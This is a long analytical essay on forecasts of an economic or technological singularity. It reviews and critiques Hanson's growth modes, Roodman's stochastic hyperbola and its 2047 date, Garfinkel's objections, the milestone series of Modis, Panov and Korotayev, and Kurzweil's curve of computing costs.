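Most of the early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but scholars copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is limited evidence of accuracy. A population database for climate research lists possible errors of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

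In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended the output series back to a million years ago. He found that faster population growth went with higher incomes from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, and he used this relation to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. But much of the world was escaping subsistence in that period, and the relation may not hold for earlier times, when nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. De Long also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman omits this adjustment because goods presumably improved before 1800 too, and he could not say by how much. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses De Long's figures without the adjustment.

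Errors in figures for the earliest periods can go unnoticed for a long time. The anthropologist Kenneth Weiss estimated in 1984 that about half a million people were alive between a million and 500,000 years ago. Roodman multiplied the two numbers behind this estimate, an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and a density of 0.28 people per square kilometre, and got 9.65 million.

### Hanson's growth modes

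Weiss's half million is one of the 54 data points in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 working paper that the economist Robin Hanson revised until 2000. Hanson proposed that the economy has grown exponentially for very long periods, each at its own nearly constant rate, and has switched to a much faster rate only a few times instead of accelerating smoothly. He calls these periods growth modes.

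In his simplest version, total output is the sum of several exponentials. A fast-growing sector can exist for a long time inside a slow-growing economy without anyone noticing it in the total. Once it is the larger part, the whole economy grows at its rate. Hanson needed four exponentials to fit the data, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to nothing he could identify. It seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. He therefore replaced the sum with a formula in which the speed of each transition can vary:

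output = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and p determines how sudden the transition is. With p = 1 the formula is an ordinary sum. A large p gives an abrupt transition, and a p near zero gives a very slow one. Hanson interprets a large p as a sign that the new way of living displaces the old, as farming displaced hunting by taking its land and labour. He interprets a small p as a sign that the two help each other. The table gives his estimates from May 2000.

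| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Doublings of output | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The 2020 date and the 6.3-year doubling time in the last row both follow from the small value of p, although industry was well established before 2020 and the world economy has never doubled that quickly. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate during a transition is a weighted average of the old and new rates, and the weight shifts along a logistic curve. With his numbers, the middle 80 percent of the shift to farming took about 2,400 years. The same part of the shift to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, so the industrial revolution is half over in this model.

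Hanson's formula implies that world output should have risen by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. It actually rose by a factor of 2, or about 2.3 if the quality of goods kept improving at the pace De Long assumed. So far, then, the second half of the transition is behind the formula's schedule.

The delay also weakens the regularity that Hanson found most striking, that each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry grows about 140 times faster than farming if its true doubling time is 6.3 years. But the economy Hanson observed was doubling about every fifteen years, only 60 times faster than farming, and *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* uses that lower figure.

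### The forecast of a fourth mode

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it grew than the one before and in how much the economy grew before it arrived. Two speed-ups are a small sample, so he added a third from biology. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years before human ancestors began to spread, so the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster than brains had. If the next speed-up matches one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

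Hanson was less successful at estimating when the next growth mode would begin. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did, the date is 2072. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. He concluded that a transition within the next century was likely if history is a sequence of modes and the next change is like the earlier ones.

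Hanson's estimate of the doubling time shortened as he revised the work. In June 1998 he expected it to be between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). By May 2000 his estimate was weeks. In the December 2000 abstract he gives it in days, and adds that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a growth mode.

Hanson also tested the method by fitting his models to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and in his series it grew 37-fold. His preferred version, with variable transitions, predicted only 22-fold growth, because with the shorter record it put the takeover by industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He reasonably concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than at timing transitions.

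### Sudden jumps and smooth acceleration

On a hyperbola, every doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so anyone who follows the growth rate gets decades of warning. With Hanson's growth modes, there is almost no warning. In his illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6 percent above its old value, for example 4.24 percent instead of 4. A year earlier, the difference was less than 0.4 percent. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Steady growth is therefore evidence against a hyperbola, but very weak evidence about whether a new growth mode is near.

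A finite sequence of exponentials has no singular date. If new modes kept arriving, each lasting a small fraction as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite period. Roodman makes this point about Hanson's model, and the table shows how closely such a sequence is related to a curve with a singularity. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. Averaged over these steps, the feedback exponent B is about 0.9. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects the economy to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

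Hanson's model of growth modes has an average error of 1.7 percent by his measure of fit, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which would have become infinite in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three, so it was bound to follow the data more closely. It may also be fitting errors in the data. In the later post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He also says there that he expects the change from foraging to farming was about as smooth as the change from farming to industry, although his fitted values of p were 2.4 and 0.094.

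### Roodman's random shocks

Roodman returned to the hyperbola and asked whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions could be chance deviations from a single accelerating trend. He couldn't test this with a smooth curve, because it includes no randomness. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, but a smooth curve treats an event like the Black Death as a temporary error that leaves the later path unchanged. Roodman also hoped that adding randomness would make an infinity possible in the model but not inevitable.

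He added two terms to the hyperbolic equation:

dx = (a·x^(1+B) + δ·x)·dt + σ·x^(1+B/2)·dW

The first term is the feedback from size to growth. The second, with a negative δ, represents things that wear out or that people forget. In the third, dW is a new random step at every instant, and σ sets the size of these shocks.

Estimating four unknown numbers from an equation like this is difficult, and Roodman chose the form of the random term partly to make it possible. He worked with x^−B, which falls to zero in a straight line when growth is purely hyperbolic. Random shocks make it move up and down along the way, and output becomes infinite when x^−B first reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller studied paths of this kind in 1951, and economists later used them in finance, so Roodman could calculate how probable each output figure was, given the one before it. He then chose the values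 of a, B, δ and σ that made the whole record most probable.

He tried the method on simulated histories for which he knew the right answer. Its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the technique Kremer had used. This shows that the method works well if history follows the equation, but doesn't test whether it does.

For output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each halving of the remaining time multiplies output by about 3.5. To see how much chance matters, he ran the model many times from 10,000 BCE. In one of the simulated histories he plotted, output exploded to infinity before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. The median explosion date was 1527. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, and the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in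 10^69.

### How firm is 2047?

Roodman's median date is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way. The range measures how precisely the data determine the median if the equation is right. It doesn't include the possibility that the equation is wrong, which is a much larger source of doubt. The table shows how the date changes with the data.

| Data | B | Median singular date |
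|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output lowered by up to 63 percent | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output raised by up to 170 percent | 0.62 | 2043 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
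| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Large errors in the ancient figures move the projected date by only a few years if the errors all go in the same direction. Recent data matter more. With figures up to 2000, the median date is 2031, 31 years after the data end. With figures up to 2019, it is 2047, 28 years after the data end. Adding 19 years of data moved the date 16 years later, almost as much as it would have moved under constant exponential growth.

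The population row supports the same conclusion. Population and output have almost the same history until about 1500 and yield similar values of B, but their dates are 128 years apart. The difference comes from the last few centuries, mainly from the fall in birth rates.

Roodman also compared each output figure with what the model predicted from earlier data. He fitted the model to data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. Output was above the 90th percentile again in 1870 and 1913, even after he added the earlier high figures to the fit. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, high and low figures would be mixed at random. The run of high figures suggests that the industrial revolution was more than a chance deviation, and the run of low ones suggests that something has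 since held growth back.

World output has grown much more slowly than a smooth hyperbola implies. With B = 0.55 and a singular date of 2047, output would have grown by about 6.5 percent in 2019. An economy that doubles in 19 years grows by 3.7 percent a year, and at that rate the same value of B puts the singularity about fifty years away, not 28. The curve also implies that output rose by 55 percent between 2019 and 2025, but it actually grew by roughly 3 percent a year, or less than 20 percent in total.

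### Why Roodman takes the infinity as a warning

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 seriously because it follows from ordinary economic theory once one assumption is removed, though he doesn't believe it will come true. Textbook growth models assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for unexplained reasons. Roodman instead lets the economy invest in technology as it invests in machines and schools.

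His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises each input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Four times as much output pays for four times as much investment, so each input then rises by four units, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. Output has grown fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Growth in such a model does not stay steady for long unless someone chooses numbers that keep it steady.

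A longer simulation in the technical paper shows how sensitive this process is to starting conditions. Roodman gave a Stone Age economy plenty of people and very little of anything else. When the other inputs started at 0.03117 units, the economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, but at 0.03107 it declined and never recovered. In another version, he added natural resources that production uses up. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier, exhausted its resources, and collapsed.

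Roodman concludes that the infinity is a sign of instability. Output might shoot up, most likely because of AI, or it might collapse, and he suspects that no realistic model would have the economy settle down for good. He says the equation must fail before it reaches infinity because inventions take time to spread, energy is limited, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. This last reason also weakens the conclusion about instability, because his simulated economies keep investing in the same proportions while they explode or run out of resources. If people cut back as a resource became scarce, the economy might never collapse.

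### Garfinkel's critique

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published a long critique of the idea that economic history points towards a singularity. He examined the claim that until the twentieth century the economy's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which would make output follow a hyperbola with B = 1.

He objected mainly to the data. Population figures for most of the world are guesses even for 1500 to 1800, and as late as the 1970s, experts' estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15 percent. He did not think anyone could infer the shape of a curve from such figures.

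He also argued that the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from the industrial era. When he fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the pre-industrial record is compatible with plain exponential growth. Even much of the rise after 1500 may have come from a single event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which allowed many more people to live in Europe, Africa and Asia.

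Garfinkel found it at least as plausible that growth came in separate episodes. He thought foragers, farmers and industrial societies had grown for different reasons. Human evolution may have been the main cause among foragers. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and animals, and built up tools and livestock, all of which was hard for people who moved from camp to camp. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He pointed out that in modern times growth can surge in a country of any size once it gets rid of bad institutions, and thought something similar could have happened on a larger scale in the past. Studies using radiocarbon dates also suggest that population surged in different regions at different times, as each began intensive farming. He considered this evidence shaky too, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that it was practically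 worthless for the question.

Christiano, who defended smooth acceleration in the discussion that followed, doubted that Garfinkel's list of differences helped Garfinkel's case. He argued that if seven separate things drive growth, it would rise gradually rather than jump unless they changed at about the same time. Garfinkel replied that economic historians generally think they did change together, within a few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others. In one account by the historian Robert Allen, trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

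### Roodman's reply

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B, since any B above 0 implies a date for the singularity. His own estimate was 0.55, so evidence against B = 1 did not count against it. He suggested that Garfinkel, whose essay mostly rejected B = 1, was really asking whether Kremer had been wrong.

He also objected that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified how errors should behave. Any curve fits any data if every gap between them counts as error, so a claim that one curve fits better needs a rule for how large errors can be and whether they can all fall on the same side of the curve for a century. Without such a rule, nobody can say how improbable the data are under either account.

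Roodman conceded that growth may well come in episodes, because his own model had given the output of 1820 a low probability, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. But he did not think that episodes make an explosion less likely, because Hanson's episodes lead to one as well. He added that even a little confidence in his model overwhelms a conventional forecast, because the model assigns infinite average output to the future. This last argument is weak. The average is infinite only because the equation allows infinite output, which Roodman agrees is impossible. With any physical ceiling, the average would depend on where one put the ceiling.

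### What the early figures can decide

Roodman is right that B = 1 is not the crucial value, but that does not establish a date for the singularity. Garfinkel's interval for B before 1700 excludes 1 but includes both 0, at which there is no singularity, and 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate. At the 2019 growth rate, the singularity could fall on any date from about 2073 onwards within that range, or never occur.

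A calculation by Christiano shows how much the evidence for early acceleration depends on the uncertain estimate of output in year 1. In the standard figures, output grew about fivefold between year 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. The series shows only about a fiftyfold increase, so growth must have sped up long before the industrial revolution. But Christiano acknowledged that the result changes if the estimate for year 1 is too low. If it should be 50 percent higher, which is within the 75 percent margin of error, output only doubled between year 1 and 1500. The same rate over the previous ten thousand years gives a hundredfold increase, while the adjusted series would show an increase of seventy-five to eighty times. Constant exponential growth from the beginning of farming to 1500 would then fit about as well as acceleration.

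The long record shows that the economy has grown much faster in the last three centuries than in any earlier period of comparable length, since no plausible error in the ancient figures could hide growth at modern rates for that long. It can't show whether this growth was the latest part of a continuous acceleration or a jump. Someone who trusts neither account can still give some probability to another acceleration because earlier ones happened. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes this as an ignorance perspective. This reasoning supports taking the possibility seriously but doesn't indicate when another acceleration might happen.

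More recent research questions whether growth is even exponential between jumps. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but only by 1 percent once it has reached 2. In the notation used for the hyperbola, this is B = −1. For the distant past, Philippon's model suggests a series of straight lines, each with a different yearly gain. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the two models statistically and found that the data favoured equal amounts even when they initially gave that model a low probability.

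Output grows with the number of workers and machines as well as with productivity, so these results don't directly contradict Roodman's figures, but they do challenge his explanation. In his simulated economies, better technology raises output, which increases investment, which makes technology improve faster. If productivity has really gained a fixed amount each year while economies became many times richer, the effect of wealth on technology has been much weaker than a singularity this century would require.

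## Lists of historical milestones

Population and output figures go back only to the first humans, so some forecasters get a longer record from the dates of major turning points since the galaxy formed or life began. They measure the gap between each event and the next, and plot it against how long ago the event happened. One list puts the invention of agriculture 11,000 years ago and the next turning point, writing and the wheel, 4,907 years ago, so the gap after agriculture is about 6,100 years. The gaps shrink from billions of years between the earliest events to decades between the latest, and with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to a finite time, which ends at the singular date.

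### The lists of Modis, Kurzweil and Panov

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) contains the series of milestones that later writers have used most. Modis first listed 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics said the choice might be biased. He then collected twelve lists from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He added a thirteenth of his own, partly because the others had neglected the twentieth century.

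The thirteen lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted them into intervals that get wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each interval contained one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

Ray Kurzweil published a similar plot, "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not find the source of the plot's data, but another chart in Kurzweil's book uses Modis's milestones without the Big Bang. Korotayev also describes a separate series of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov first presented in 2003. The table compares parts of the two series.

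| Period | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 50 million years ago | First mammals, birds and dinosaurs (210 million); flowering plants (139 million); first primates, dinosaurs die out (54.6 million) | Rise of reptiles (235 million); dinosaurs die out (66 million) |
| 3 million to 300,000 years ago | Stone tools (2.2 million); *Homo sapiens* (555,000); fire (325,000) | Stone tools (1.8 million); fire (650,000); standardised stone tools (400,000) |
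| Since 1400 | Renaissance and printing (1461); industrial revolution (1775); modern physics, cars and aeroplanes (1900); transistor, DNA and nuclear energy (1950); internet (1995) | Printing and manufacture (about 1500); steam and electricity (about 1835); information revolution (1950); end of the communist bloc (1991) |

### Korotayev's curve

Andrey Korotayev works in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history. He followed Panov in dividing one by each gap, which turns it into a rate. A gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 events per year. He then looked for the singular date at which a curve of the form *constant divided by a power of the remaining time* fitted best. For the series that Kurzweil took from Modis, he found

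events per year = 2.054 / (remaining time in years)^1.003

with a singular date of 2029. For Panov's series the constant is 1.886, the power 1.01 and the date 2027. The fits have an R² of 0.9989 and 0.9991. R² is the share of the variation in the plotted values that a curve accounts for, so these are almost perfect.

Since the power is nearly 1 and the constant nearly 2, each gap is about half the time remaining until the singular date. An event 2,000 years before that date is followed by the next about 1,000 years later, and an event 200 years before it is followed by the next about 100 years later.

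Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since an exponential has no singular date. Part of the confusion comes from the choice of horizontal axis. Modis also fitted an exponential, but against each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date. On his curve, the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 each time, so the series does reach a singular date. The next four gaps would last 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and every remaining milestone would arrive within 26 years.

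Whether these curves concentrate change near the singular date depends on how much each milestone counts. Korotayev counts every milestone as one step. On his curve, about ten milestones fall between a thousand years and one year before the singular date, the same number as between a million and a thousand years before it. Modis assumes instead that all milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore inversely proportional to that time. The next milestone after the origin of life, 4 billion years ago, came 2 billion years later, while the gap after the 1950 milestone, which comprises the transistor, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA, is 45 years. By Modis's rule, the 1950 milestone added over forty million times as much complexity as the origin of life. He has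 no separate measure of complexity to test this against.

The curves also predict later milestones. Starting from the internet in 1995, Korotayev's curve gives new milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and another in late 2026. In an update of his 2002 forecast, Modis says that his exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. A defender of Korotayev's curve could name deep learning for 2012 and large language models for 2020. No rule fixed in advance decides whether these count, so almost any record of events could be read as confirming or contradicting the predictions.

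### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev thinks the singular date, around 2029, marks an inflection point after which change slows down, not a time when it speeds up enormously. His main reason is that world population, which had followed a hyperbola with almost the same singular date, stopped following it in the early 1970s, half a century before that date. He thinks the pace of historical change has begun to slow too, and cites research on slowing innovation and economic growth.

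He supports the comparison with calculations by Alexey Fomin. From each of Panov's human-era turning points to the next, population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, and the gaps between turning points shrank by about the same factor. The number of turning points per year therefore rose in proportion to population, as one would expect if more people have more ideas. But any two series that follow hyperbolas towards the same date show this proportionality, whether or not one causes the other. Population growth also can't explain the acceleration over the billions of years before there were people.

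A hyperbola has no inflection point, so Korotayev's reading does not come from his fit. The milestones can't confirm it either, because he dates the change in population and output growth to 1973, and the last complete gap between milestones begins in 1950 in both series. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on the population and economic data, not on the milestones.

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, applied the same equation to technology alone and got a date in the early twenty-second century, with an R² of 0.99 over 40,000 years. They divide history into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in the 1950s. Each system passes through the same six phases, starting when new methods first appear in a few places and ending when conditions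 for the next system develop. They find that each phase took up a similar share of every completed system, and they use those shares to forecast the phases still to come.

In the Technology Networks interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, Korotayev gave the date as 2106, plus or minus 20 to 30 years. He said the first three systems lasted 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and that the present one, which began in 1955, will last 135 to 160. It would therefore end between 2090 and 2115, a range that includes 2106. The earlier systems shortened at an uneven rate. The second lasted about a third as long as the first, and the third about an eighteenth as long as the second.

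Korotayev also said in the interview that one singularity occurred in 2018, and that a new acceleration would begin around 2030 and be no stronger than the one in the 1950s and 1960s. If the pace can slow, recover and slow again within a century, a single hyperbola is a poor way to predict the pace in any particular decade.

### A steady history that seems to accelerate

A list of milestones can produce Korotayev's curve even if nothing accelerates. Suppose that exactly one important event happens every year, and that someone compiles a list in 2000. She knows recent decades well and distant centuries poorly, so she keeps one event each time the number of years left until 2000 halves. The table shows part of her list.

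| Event kept | Years before 2000 | Gap to next event kept | Share of events kept | Events kept per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1,280 | 640 years | 1 in 640 | 0.0016 |
| 1360 | 640 | 320 years | 1 in 320 | 0.0031 |
| 1680 | 320 | 160 years | 1 in 160 | 0.0063 |
| 1840 | 160 | 80 years | 1 in 80 | 0.0125 |
| 1920 | 80 | 40 years | 1 in 40 | 0.025 |
| 1960 | 40 | 20 years | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |

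The last column equals 2 divided by the number of years before 2000. This is almost exactly Korotayev's curve, with a singular date of 2000 and an R² of 1, although the true rate never changed. All of the acceleration comes from the fourth column. If she had made her list in 1900 using the same rule, the singular date would have been 1900.

Kevin Kelly wrote in The Technium that any log-log graph measured back from the present will show a singularity at time zero, which is now. The blogger Kevin Drum had noticed the same thing in Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity". In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he wrote that if one continued the line, the singularity should be on our doorstep, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, and that a forecaster needs an ordinary time axis and must also show that growth will not level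 off. His reply answers Drum, but it also means that the chart can't be used to date a singularity.

Korotayev lets the singular date vary in the fit instead of fixing it at the present. But only the latest milestones have much effect on the fitted date, and the billions of years before them add almost no information about it. Moving the date from 2029 to 2059 lengthens the time remaining until it by 0.3 percent measured from the invention of agriculture, 5 percent from the Renaissance and 38 percent from 1950. If each gap between milestones equals the time remaining at its start divided by 2.054, the gap from 1775 to 1900 implies a singular date of about 2032, the gap from 1900 to 1950 implies 2003, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 implies 2042.

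The singular date also depends on the choice of the last event. Panov's final gap ends with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Had he ended it with an event in 2001, that gap alone would imply a singular date almost twenty years later. Panov himself used a different method on the same series and calculated a date of 2004, which had just passed when he published it. Korotayev also mentions the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated two dates from human history, 1921 and 2025. Korotayev notes that 2025 is close to his own result, but 1921 was only twelve years away when Adams wrote.

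### Why a high R² proves little

The time before the singular date in Modis's series ranges from ten billion years to less than a century. Because this range is so wide, even large errors hardly affect R². If each of these times were wrong by a factor of two, some too long and some too short, R² would still be about 0.98. Modis's milestone for the extinction of the dinosaurs is 11 million years later than Panov's. That difference is more than twice the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, but the two dates are close together on a logarithmic scale.

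The plotted quantities also depend on each other. The gap after an event that happened a thousand years ago cannot be longer than a thousand years, because the next event would lie in the future, so long gaps are possible only far back in time. If each new event fell at a random point between the previous one and the present, a list as long as Modis's would typically have an R² of about 0.97.

The reported values are even higher, so the milestones are more evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale than they would be by chance, with gaps typically within about 20 percent of the curve. History might be that regular, but Modis's method would also produce such spacing, because he used intervals that widen with age and took one milestone from each. A person choosing twenty well-separated turning points by hand could easily produce it too.

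### Agreement between independent lists

Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen milestones selectively by plotting fifteen lists by different authors, including several that Modis had used, on one chart. In all of them, the gaps between milestones shrank towards the present, which he took as evidence that he had not invented the acceleration.

Korotayev says he had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, and took the two series seriously only after he got nearly the same equation from both. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and shared no sources, since Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists and Modis on Western ones. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both series, and the two have little in common between the Cambrian explosion (the rapid appearance of most animal groups) and modern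 humans.

This rules out copying but not a shared bias, since both men looked back from about 2000 and knew far more about recent centuries than remote ones. If two lists contain mostly different events and still give the same curve, the curve may come from how people choose events. The constructed list, whose events are all alike, also gives this curve.

The lists also narrow in subject as they approach the present. Modis's series starts with galaxies, passes through animals and plants in general, and then follows the ancestry of one species. It includes the first orangutan, 16.5 million years ago, but no comparable event in the later history of insects or fish. Then it turns to inventions, often within a few countries. Each time the subject narrows, the compiler can include events that would have been too small for the earlier part. Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge in *The Singularity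 in Big History* that human perception raises a question about whether the trends are real.

Sagan's list shows how much format can affect the spacing of milestones. He compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which one second stands for nearly 500 years. From 4,800 years ago to the present, his entries come every 400 or 500 years, so the list shows no acceleration over recorded history. Modis suggested that Sagan was reporting what happened in each second of the calendar. Other authors may also have spaced their entries by habit, but less strictly, which would be harder to detect.

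None of this shows that change has been steady, and the evidence of faster growth in world output does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But we can't tell from a list whether change really accelerated or recent events are just remembered in more detail, unless its compiler used a test of importance that works equally well for every period.

### Modis's case for a slowdown

Modis used the same milestones as Kurzweil but reached the opposite conclusion. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic process. The bell-shaped curve peaked in about 1990 and put the next gaps between milestones at 38, 45 and 69 years. He preferred it because it fitted better and because the exponential would have put milestones five days apart within 25 years, which he considered absurd.

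Modis also gave reasons why complexity should level off. A network with too many connections adapts badly, so growing complexity may eventually limit its own further growth. He has also argued that societies restrain trends that get out of hand, as they did with car deaths, AIDS and population growth. These are reasons to expect a limit at some point, but they don't show that it is near.

The better fit is also weak evidence. The two curves differ mainly at the end, where the gaps from 1900 to 1950 and from 1950 to 1995 are almost equal instead of halving. Those dates came mainly from Modis's own list, and he had to assign an arbitrary margin of error to any milestone with only one source. Taken literally, his symmetrical curve also implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, with roughly 15 billion years left, and Modis accepted this.

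Modis has since replaced the series with 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. The 28 years between the internet and AI are longer than the 13 his exponential curve predicted and shorter than the 38 his logistic curve predicted. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster that includes bioengineering and quantum computing, and expects it to add less complexity than AI.

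The dates of older events changed considerably between the two series. Fire moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, which puts it before *Homo sapiens* instead of after. The peak of the curve also moved, and now falls between the internet and AI, at about 2015 if one interpolates between their dates. In 24 years, Modis's estimate of when change was fastest has moved about 25 years later, or about one year per year, much as the singular date does in the constructed list.

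## Computing costs and measures of AI capability

Lists of milestones depend on someone's judgement of which events mattered, but computing power per dollar can be calculated from a machine's price and the number of calculations it performs per second, whether it is a calculating machine of 1890 or a chip of 2023. Kurzweil used his milestone chart to argue that change had sped up, but he based his predicted dates on the falling cost of computing. More recently, researchers have measured what AI systems can do, and some forecasters have fitted the results with curves that rise to infinity at a specific date.

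### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress speeds up because people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He expected each technology to follow an S-curve and reach its limits, after which another would replace it and growth would continue. In computing he counted five up to then: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019 without stopping the wider trend.

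Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would form a straight line. The doubling time was three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and about one year by 2001.

His model has two steps. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys. People learn to build better computers by using the ones they have, so V grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that total spending on computers, N, has also grown exponentially, and that more computers in use mean faster learning:

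dV/dt = a·N·V

The percentage growth rate is a·N. It rises exponentially, so V follows a double exponential, which has no singular date. The curve he fitted to the machines is

log₁₀ V = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

with V in calculations per second per $1,000. On this curve, the doubling time is 3 years in 1925, 1.2 years in 2000, 8 months in 2045 and still 4 months in 2100. It halves about every 57 years. This is far gentler than the acceleration that Bess finds absurd in *Appendix L*.

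The curve stays finite because Kurzweil's formula has spending on computing grow at a fixed rate, whatever happens to V. In his verbal argument, though, people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective. If spending rose in proportion to V, the equation would be dV/dt = a·V², a hyperbola with B = 1 and a singular date. The verbal argument therefore leaves open whether the curve has a singular date.

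### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gets dates from the curve by comparing computers with brains. In 2001 he estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023 and enough to match ten billion brains in about 2049.

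His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a slightly lower figure of 10^16 calculations per second per brain and dates the singularity to 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second. The world would by then spend $10^12 a year on computing, a billion times that amount of money, so each year's new hardware would perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the singularity, because he thinks it would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new hardware would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together.

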